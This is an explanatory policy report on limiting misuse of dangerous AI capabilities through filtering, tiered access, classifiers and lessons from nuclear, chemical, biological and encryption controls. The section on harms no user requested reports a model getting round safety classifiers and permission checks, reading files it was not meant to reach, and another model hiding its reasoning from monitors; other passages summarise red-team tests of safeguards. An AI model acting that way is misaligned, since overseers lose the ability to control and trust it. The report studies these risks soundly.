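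This shows that a filtered model can still understand dangerous information when researchers give it a passage containing the answer, but not that it could find the information for itself. A real project would involve finding and combining information from many sources. Rathi and Radford think more capable models might be able to do this with a search tool, though they didn't test it. Maiwald and colleagues suspect, also without having tested it, that protein models able to look up related sequences could have the same weakness.

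O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who has the search tool could read the source themselves, so the AI would add little uplift. This is a good answer when the person only needs a fact, but it is less convincing when the source is a technical paper that a novice can't follow, since explaining such papers is one of the things language models do best.

Rathi and Radford are hopeful for a different reason, which is that a model without the knowledge has to look it up and reason through it at length, giving a monitoring system more chances to notice misuse. That would help a company that runs the model on its own computers, but not one that has released it for anyone to download.

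Filtering may be least effective for an AI like Amodei's virtual biologist. If it can make discoveries that no human scientist has made, it could presumably also rediscover knowledge that its developers left out of its training data, especially if it could run experiments. This is conjecture, because no public experiment has tested filtering on a model anywhere near that capable.

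## Can the same model be safe for some users and closed to others?

The companies with the most capable models mostly leave the dangerous abilities in place and try to control who can use them. Pharmacies similarly stock morphine but give it only to people with a prescription.

### One model with two names

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected users. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as calling them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The two have identical parameters, so any difference in their behavior comes from the software and rules around them.

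Without those safeguards, the model has serious dangerous abilities. Anthropic judges that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it can't replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. In a test based on flaws in an older version of Firefox, it wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. (The test left out some of the browser's usual protections.)

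The public can't use much of this. When Fable's safeguards detect a risky request, they usually pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards detected hacking so consistently that the company considers Fable's performance on such tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic therefore accepts that the same system can have both beneficial and catastrophic capabilities, at least for hacking and known weapons. But it argues that selling the model to a hospital need not make a catastrophe more likely if a murderer can't get at its dangerous capabilities.

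### How the safeguards work

The first safeguard is trained refusal. Developers reward a model during training for declining harmful requests, so that it tends to refuse them by itself. Anthropic tested this tendency without the other safeguards, using requests in seven languages on 16 subjects from drugs to violence. The model gave a harmless response to 94.7 per cent of the harmful requests, and to 99.5 per cent when it had the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its website. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Even one failure in 200 adds up to many failures when millions of people use a model.

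Companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that sort requests and answers into safe and unsafe. Anthropic's system for detecting hacking has two stages. A simple program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags those that seem to be about hacking. A second language model then checks only the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block them.

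Using two stages saves money. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the second model adds 30 per cent to the cost of each conversation it examines. If the probe selects one conversation in ten for it to examine, the total cost rises by only 3 per cent rather than 30. Amodei has written that classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, which is noticeable but affordable.

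Refusals and classifiers cannot establish who is asking, and a terrorist could claim to work at a university. Identity checks are meant to solve this problem. In a trusted-access programme, the company verifies a person or organisation and then relaxes some safeguards for them.

### Who gets the stronger version

Anthropic has one programme for each of the two main dangers. At launch, biologists could apply for access to Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards on biology. The company planned to offer the model to security researchers through its Cyber Verification Program "in the near future". Until then, it recommended that they use Opus 5 through that programme.

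OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes the Blue tier as the starting point for most approved defenders. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) adds that a Red tier covers authorised attacks, and that the public version of Astra won't write even a simple exploit to demonstrate a flaw. Astra's full hacking abilities went to a smaller group, which Fortune (2026) says includes the US government. Together, these arrangements give four levels of access:

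| Level | Who has access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public version of Astra | Paying customers | Review code and fix flaws, but not write exploits |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Use general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defence |
| Daybreak Red | Approved users with permission to attack a system | Carry out authorised attacks |
| Early testing of Astra | The US government, protectors of critical infrastructure and other trusted organisations | Use Astra's full hacking abilities |

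OpenAI plans to give more defenders these abilities through Daybreak Blue once it is confident about how Astra behaves. It declined to name the companies in the first group, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial interest in widening access.

Trusted access also depends on the users having good intentions. A government that wanted to stay in power permanently could pass every identity check, and so could an employee who later decided to sell what he learned. The developer has even more access than its customers. For testing, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its model that has no safeguards.

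### What legitimate users lose

Access control is most attractive if it blocks only the harmful uses. Anthropic tries to do this for hacking by asking whether a skill helps attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1 will search for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in the compiled programs that computers run. Defenders usually have their software's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

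This is a sensible rule, but it can't completely separate defenders from attackers. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, so an attacker can ask Fable to search it too. A defender may also need to check a program whose maker won't release the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for making the requests it blocks.

False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 of every million questions about viruses come from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop almost all the attackers' questions, but it will also block about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one blocked question in a thousand will be dangerous.

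Defenders have complained about such refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many get high refusal rates from all the leading models. In August, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. According to Inc. Russia, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model while fighting off a cyberattack because the safety limits on closed American models had blocked its requests.

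Trained refusal is probably not the main reason harmless requests are blocked. In Anthropic's tests on sensitive but harmless requests, the model behind Fable 5.1 wrongly refused none when used directly and 0.34 per cent on the company's website. These tests left out the classifiers, which Anthropic has set to block some harmless work to widen the safety margin. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does.

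Biologists have not had the same relief, because Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that those safeguards also send certain questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Unless Anthropic has approved her for Mythos, a biologist whose question triggers the safeguards gets help from a weaker model, so she loses the extra benefit for that question along with the extra danger.

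Approval may also depend on where she works. tbreak, a technology site, reported at the launch that Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of organisations in the United States. A laboratory elsewhere might have equally good reasons to study a dangerous virus, and during an outbreak its work might be more urgent. Wider approval would help such laboratories, but it would also give Anthropic more people to check and more accounts that someone could misuse.

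### How well the safeguards hold

The published tests of Fable 5.1's defences against misuse for hacking are encouraging. Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours testing them and sent more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the model's answers contributed to one, but Anthropic expects that less capable models could have helped about as much. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

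Anthropic concludes that getting round the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The evidence supports this for people with limited time, but less so for a government agency that could keep trying for months. Anthropic does have an important advantage over such an attacker, because it runs the model on its own computers and can watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and correct a weakness for everyone at once.

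Restricting a model to selected organisations can fail too, because people outside them may still get access. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that a group on the chat service Discord got access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it to chosen partners. Nothing suggests that the group caused a disaster.

Theft would be much worse, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters. Someone who stole Fable's would also have Mythos, and could run it without the classifiers or identity checks. Trained refusal is part of the model and would remain, but further training can weaken it. A company that relies on access control therefore has to protect the model itself at least as carefully as it checks its users.

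### Open-weight models a few months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the most capable models by about four months. In July, AISI put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

If those gaps continue, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, because a model can match another on average and still be worse at a particular dangerous task. But it suggests that keeping one model closed delays the spread of its abilities by only months.

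Sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) describes Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 as rapidly catching up with the leading models. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) argues that Chinese models have consistently been months behind in evaluations over the past year, and that Americans tend to exaggerate how quickly China is catching up. Even if Qian is right, a steady gap of several months is short compared with the years it takes to develop a vaccine or replace old software.

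Some open-weight developers reject the idea that closed models are safer. According to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told his staff that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight. The Hugging Face case partly supports him, because an open-weight model helped a defender whom closed models had refused. But an attacker could get the same model just as easily, and its developer couldn't withdraw it after discovering a problem. The Chinese government may also have doubts. Business Standard cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's most advanced open models.

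Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, is more cautious than Tang. He told a science symposium that AI's abilities in hacking and biology "will reach a threshold where they can actually cause harm", as BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reported on 9 November. He expects AI to speed up drug discovery but also to create risks of biological weapons and new pandemics, and he urged all Chinese and open-source developers to take those risks seriously. But he thinks open models can also strengthen defences, and Inc. Russia reports that he favours a mix of open and closed models.

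He warned that biology may be harder to manage than hacking. According to Inc. Russia, this is because attack and defence are harder to separate in biology. This matches Anthropic's experience. The company could relax its rules on defensive programming but had no equally simple way to tell a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's.

Tencent's approach combines open release with an attempt to remove dangerous abilities. It says its new model, Hy4, keeps the abilities needed for cyber defence but not those needed for attack, and can't turn basic biological knowledge into usable laboratory instructions. If this is true, Hy4 is evidence that developers can separate some useful abilities from dangerous ones. But this is Tencent's own claim, and BigGo Finance says the company had promised to publish a full safety report along with the model's parameters. Once these are published, outsiders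 will be able to check whether the attack abilities are gone and whether further training brings them back.

### When no user asked for the harm

All these safeguards are designed mainly to prevent misuse, but a model can also misbehave without a malicious user. Identity checks wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Classifiers might still stop some of this behaviour, because they can detect an attack whether or not anyone requested it. But a capable model may find ways past them. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an aim of its own. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to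 read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour as low, up from very low. It says it changed the rating because it is less certain after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and it doesn't think Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous in this respect than the previous model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports progress in realistic tests of browsing and office work, where the model was significantly less likely to take destructive steps such as making unauthorised transactions. But Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* notes that the model can hide its reasoning from the company's internal monitors, which would make a deliberate plan harder to catch.

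Trusted access can make this problem slightly worse. The people a company trusts most get the version with the weakest filters, and they often use it on important systems. Even if they intend no harm, there are fewer safeguards to stop the model if it starts an attack that nobody requested.

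## What do nuclear technology, chemistry, biology and cryptography show?

Governments were trying to spread the benefits of dangerous technologies without the harms long before AI companies existed. Nuclear technology, chemistry, biology and cryptography are useful precedents because people tried different controls on each, and we know roughly how they turned out.

### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

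Only 0.711 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb makers usually want about 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of connected centrifuges, each of which separates the two forms slightly.

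Engineers measure this effort with a method that the physicist Paul Dirac developed in 1941. FAS's *Separation Theory*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains why they need one. A centrifuge full of pure uranium-235 would run exactly as usual but enrich nothing, so the change in concentration is a poor measure of how well the machine works. Dirac instead gave each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, its share of uranium-235:

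V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

An even mixture of the two forms of uranium has a value of zero, and the value rises as the mixture gets closer to being purely one form. The work done is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, and an example from MIT treats the cost of enrichment as proportional to it.

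Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of 90 per cent uranium and its waste, called tails, still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. To supply enough uranium-235, the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, and it leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. The work is:

1 × V(0.90) + 217.25 × V(0.003) − 218.25 × V(0.00711) ≈ 193 units

If the plant first makes a weaker product and then enriches that, most of the work goes into the first step:

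| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% |
| Reactor fuel (4%) | 27 kg | 50 units | 74% |
| Uranium at 20% | 4.6 kg | 16 units | 92% |

These figures assume that the plant stops the second step when its leftovers match natural uranium and feeds them back in at the start. If it strips them down to 0.3 per cent uranium-235 instead, the shares are 66 and 90 per cent. Either way, the early stages take most of the enrichment work because they remove most of the unwanted material. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel has 24, and uranium enriched to 20 per cent has 4.

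A large power reactor uses very roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Enriching that much uranium to 4 per cent takes about 105,000 units of enrichment work. The same work could instead produce about 550 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, enough for around 20 bombs at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. The enrichment plant's operators would have to reconnect the centrifuges, but they would already own nearly everything they needed.

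The same enrichment plant can produce both reactor fuel and material for a bomb. A plant that can fuel even one large reactor has far more capacity than a first bomb requires. But a country can have nuclear power without owning an enrichment plant, because it can buy the fuel. Similarly, an AI company can sell a model's answers without handing over the model.

### From international ownership to inspection

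In 1946, a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a way to separate peaceful nuclear work from weapons. Their proposal, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, starts from the problem that the two are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If a country only promised not to build bombs, its rivals would have to trust it.

The consultants unanimously concluded that inspection alone wouldn't be enough. A single large enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Few talented people would want such a job. Inspectors also couldn't look for a method they had never heard of, so the controlling agency would have to do its own research.

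*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed giving an international agency a monopoly on the dangerous activities, including mining uranium, enriching it, and making plutonium, the other main bomb material. Countries and companies could carry out the safe activities, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. The report defined an activity as safe if, with only minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted.

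Some power reactors were to count as safe because they would use "denatured" fuel, which contains added material that makes it hard to use in a bomb. An operator who diverted the fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons. But the agency would have to make this fuel in dangerous reactors, which would need to produce about one kilowatt for each kilowatt from the safe ones. The State Department (1946) issued a clarification that April because people had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could give. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as technology changed.

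The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the United States' proposal to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. According to one work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 took nearly the opposite approach, spreading civilian nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. It led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) judges that the programme probably sped up the spread of weapons, but also created much of the system that later slowed that spread.

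India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed how weak a promise of peaceful use could be. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it. India made the device with plutonium extracted from the reactor's fuel and called the test a peaceful explosion. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to coordinate limits on their nuclear exports.

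The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections, called safeguards, for members without nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, seal it, monitor it with cameras and check the totals against a country's records. A country may enrich uranium to 4 per cent, but it's difficult to enrich it further at a declared plant without being noticed. Safeguards work less well at secret sites. Iraq hid a large weapons programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

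Still, far fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, dozens have become able to build or acquire them, but only ten have ever had them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Safeguards are part of the reason, because they let a country show its neighbours that it wasn't building a bomb, which reduced the neighbours' reasons to build one. Another part is that countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection.

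### Fertiliser, explosives and poison gas

Just before the First World War, the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a process that makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Factories turn ammonia into fertiliser, and by common estimates almost half the world's people depend on food grown with it. Factories can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which arms makers need for most military explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile's natural nitrates in the First World War, German factories made ammonia for both explosives and fertiliser.

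Ammonia synthesis is the least separable of the four precedents. Any plant that can supply ammonia for fertilizer can also supply it for explosives, because both start from the same molecule. The process has also been both beneficial and catastrophic, as the inseparability argument requires, since it helped to feed billions of people and helped to supply wars that killed millions. Yet hardly anyone thinks the world should have done without it. Even when a technology's benefits and catastrophic harms are inseparable, it can make sense to accept the technology and try to prevent the wars in which it would be used.

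Ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and an explosive ingredient. Timothy McVeigh used it in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Some countries limit who can buy it or require producers to dilute it, much as the 1946 consultants wanted to denature uranium. These restrictions make bombs harder to build, but bomb makers have sometimes succeeded with the diluted product.

Chemical weapons raise a similar problem, because industry needs many of the same poisons. Phosgene, for example, killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore covers any toxic chemical, not just those on a fixed list. It treats a chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This lets plastics factories keep phosgene while banning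 its use in artillery shells.

Inspectors can't observe intent directly, but the quantity of a chemical can indicate it. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, but it has no use for ten tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and allows them only for purposes such as medical research and protection.

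By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The main failure was Syria, which joined in 2013 and later attacked its own people with sarin and chlorine. Unlike sarin, chlorine has an essential civilian use, disinfecting water. The treaty's rules made it possible to identify the crime but not to take the material away from a government determined to use it.

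### Bird flu research and the problem of publication

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look for in wild viruses.

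A list of mutations that serves as a warning to health officials could also guide an attacker. In December 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Officials considered sending the missing parts only to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do this quickly. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year.

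The dispute is a clear example of knowledge that can be used for both benefit and harm. Nobody can take back a published result the way a country can stop selling reactor fuel. After publication, the remaining protection was the difficulty of doing the experiments.

The American government restricted this kind of research several times over the following years. Its current policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy could apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists. The policy covers work that could significantly harm society, such as making an agent spread more easily. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

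Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as ruling out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy also rules out recreating the 1918 flu virus and making mirror organisms. The government has therefore mostly stopped trying to get the benefits of such experiments safely. But it generally allows work done entirely on a computer and plans to set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

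A broad rule can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but it is harder to interpret. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) republished an account of scientists' reactions. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out to be too strict or too lax. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 are still paused, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of these pauses are probably false alarms, as when AI companies' classifiers block harmless questions.

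An earlier attempt at restraint in biology went better. In the 1970s, scientists worried that combining DNA from different organisms might create microbes that cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. Research then continued under restrictions. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community with shared norms and a narrow technical question. Agreement was harder to enforce by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of genetically edited babies, violating his country's rules. Other researchers had known about his work but hadn't stopped it.

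### Why weak encryption didn't stay safe

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government matter. Academic researchers then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Online shopping and banking now depend on it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) feared that foreign governments and criminals would use the same methods to hide from it. The government classified encryption products as munitions, and in the early 1990s companies could usually export them only if the products used short keys, often 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million keys a second would test them all in about 13 days, and a thousand such computers would take about 18 minutes. For a 128-bit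 key, the thousand computers would need about 10²² years.

The US government hoped that short keys would adequately protect honest foreign customers while still letting the NSA read what it needed to. But a thief with enough computers could also guess any key short enough for the NSA to guess, and computers kept getting cheaper. An alternative was to give everyone strong encryption but leave a spare key with a trusted organisation, so that law enforcement could read messages with permission. That organisation would become an obvious target for spies, however, and criminals could use software without a spare key.

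The controls failed for several reasons:

- Programmers could copy and share strong encryption software, so determined users got it anyway.
- American companies lost sales to foreign competitors that could offer stronger products, as *Restricting dangerous research* also notes.
- Banks, hospitals and online shops needed strong encryption to protect their customers.
- Courts began to ask whether restrictions on publishing computer code violated the right to free speech.

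In 1996, a National Academies study concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government removed most of the export restrictions within a few years.

Developers had built the weak export option into common standards, and many systems still supported it after the law changed. Vermeer links this to serious security flaws that researchers found in 2015, and to others found in 2023 in radio equipment that public safety organisations use. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they also left ordinary users less secure.

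Nobody found a version of encryption that protected only honest people. But encryption is mainly defensive, and a criminal who uses it to hide his messages still has to carry out the crime. The 1996 study could therefore reasonably conclude that everyone should have it. The same reasoning wouldn't justify publishing instructions for causing a pandemic.

### What made separation possible

Nuclear control benefited from a scarce input. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that the problem would have been "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Nuclear facilities are also large and easy to recognise, and an attacker who understands the physics still has years of industrial work to do. The participants were mostly governments, few enough to negotiate with one another. The other precedents lacked some or all of these advantages:

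| | Scarce input | Visible facilities | Long way from knowledge to harm | Few actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients | Large factories only | Somewhat | No |
| Dangerous pathogens | Mostly no | Often no | Yes, for now | No |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No |
| Training a leading AI model | Yes, advanced chips | Yes, large data centres | Varies | Yes, for now |
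| Using a copied AI model | Fewer chips | Often no | Varies | No |

Another advantage in the nuclear case is that inspectors can tell the dangerous product from the ordinary one. Few civilian projects need uranium enriched to 90 per cent, so an inspector who finds a hidden supply has good reason to be suspicious. Inspectors can similarly ask a chemical company why it has a tonne of a particular poison.

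Training the most capable models resembles uranium enrichment in some respects. Microsoft used thousands of chips for more than a month on just the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, which would be hard for an individual to do. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Hatz describes proposals to monitor these chips much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers she reviews, thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as a nuclear one if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods early.

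But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and a data centre that trains a medical model looks the same from outside as one that trains a hacking model. An inspector could count the chips and estimate how much training had taken place, but would have to test the model to find out what it could do. If developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer or more ordinary chips, the chips they need will also stop being scarce. AI would then be closer to the hypothetical situation in which atomic energy comes from clay.

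The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker once a model has been trained. At one byte per parameter, MAI-Base-2's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft because the remaining uranium weighs less than it should, but copying a model leaves the original in place. If the developer releases the model's weights openly, people can copy them without stealing anything.

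The purpose-and-quantity rule for chemicals also works poorly for AI, because a murderer may need only a few correct answers, far fewer than an honest researcher asks for in a week. An AI company can look for suspicious patterns in what people ask, but only if the model runs on the company's computers. Vermeer therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any control that depends substantially on limiting the distribution of software or model parameters.

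Some of the strongest limits on nuclear technology came after Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger. Hatz reports that researchers see no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. Controls on chips would have to come before a catastrophe, and before companies had copied or published the models that those controls were supposed to prevent.

### An adviser in all four fields

AI also differs from the precedents because it can supply expertise in all of them. The same general-purpose model could help someone enrich uranium, plan a chemical synthesis, grow a virus or encrypt messages, so it might weaken several older systems of control at once.

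The condition most at risk is the difficulty of using knowledge to cause harm. After the H5N1 papers appeared, the public was protected partly because few people had the skill to repeat the work. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. In other tests, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble pieces of DNA correctly. Both are useful for medicine, but they also suggest that AI is beginning to replace some of the training and practical skill needed to make a published method work.

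The physical controls are still useful. Even with perfect advice, turning 218 kilograms of natural uranium into a kilogram of bomb material requires a plant to do the 193 units of work, and the plant would still be fairly conspicuous. The objection is strongest for biology, where the materials are more common, a small laboratory may be enough and microbes can multiply. It is weaker for a large chemical attack, which would still require tonnes of material. Governments could respond by relying more on physical controls, including screening DNA orders.

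AI might also weaken the physical controls by finding new ways around them. The 1946 consultants classed enrichment as dangerous "by any methods now known to us", and wanted an agency that did its own research because inspectors can't look for a process they have never heard of. Researchers took decades to move from the huge enrichment plants of the 1940s to smaller centrifuge plants that are easier to hide. An AI that compressed decades of science into years could bring the next such change sooner, and inspectors would need similar AI to keep up.

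None of the four precedents offers much guidance on loss of control, because none involves a technology that plans or deceives. A virus can spread uncontrolled, but it doesn't plan. The IAEA monitors governments that may lie about their nuclear material, and an equivalent agency for AI might also have to check for deception by the models.

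## Can protective technologies be developed first?

Most of the controls on dangerous technologies delayed the danger rather than permanently removing it. The delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. Differential technology development is a plan to prepare by speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

### Changing the order of inventions

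In a 2002 paper on risks to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence when it arrived and what arrived before it. In biology, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

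Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper called *Differential Technology Development*. They separate technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it, and they divide the second group by how each one helps. In the case of coal power and climate change, equipment that captures a power station's carbon is a safety technology, because it makes coal power itself less harmful. A sea wall is a defensive technology, because it protects people without changing the power station. Solar panels are a substitute, because they supply the electricity more safely.

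Alignment research is a safety technology for AI, while a vaccine against an AI-designed virus would be a defensive one. A narrow system such as AlphaFold could partly substitute for a more dangerous AI scientist.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, named a similar plan "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in a November 2023 essay. He is enthusiastic about technology, but wants people to favour inventions that make it easier to defend than to attack. The "d" also stands for decentralised, because he doesn't want protection to depend on a powerful central authority. A government that watched everyone might catch more terrorists, but it would be very hard to remove.

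Buterin restated the idea in January 2025 but conceded that accelerating protective technologies might not be enough if superintelligence was only a few years away. He proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If liability looked insufficient, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

Even if the inseparability claim is true, and every AI able to repair the world's software can also attack it, defenders can use such an AI before attackers get anything comparable. With an eight-month lead, they would finish six months of repairs in time, but two years of repairs would leave people exposed for 16 months. Developing protection first therefore depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly people can put the protection in place.

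### Why more searching can help attackers first

The offence-defence balance is how easy a technology makes attack relative to defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that a technology's balance can depend on how much both sides invest. In some kinds of conflict, greater investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

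Software flaws are one of their examples. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability *a* and defenders find it with probability *d*, independently of each other. If defenders fix everything they find, the average number of flaws that attackers can use is:

100 × *a* × (1 − *d*)

When both sides search equally hard, the number rises and then falls:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that attackers can use |
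|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The dangerous period is in the middle of the table, because attackers miss most flaws at the top, and both attackers and defenders find nearly all of them at the bottom.

Defenders can avoid most of this danger if they get a better tool first. If they can find 90 per cent of the flaws while attackers can still find only 10 per cent, attackers can use just one flaw on average. When attackers also reach 90 per cent, that number rises to nine, still well below 25. The improvement comes entirely from the order of access, because the tool helps both sides equally.

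In some ways, the example makes defense look easier than it is. An attacker may need only one of the nine flaws, and real programmers keep adding new ones. But two sides using similar AI models would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders by leaving fewer that only the attackers know about.

### Defenders get Mythos Preview first

Anthropic tried this in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers responsible for important software. Carlini and colleagues hoped these partners could begin securing their systems before similar models became widely available.

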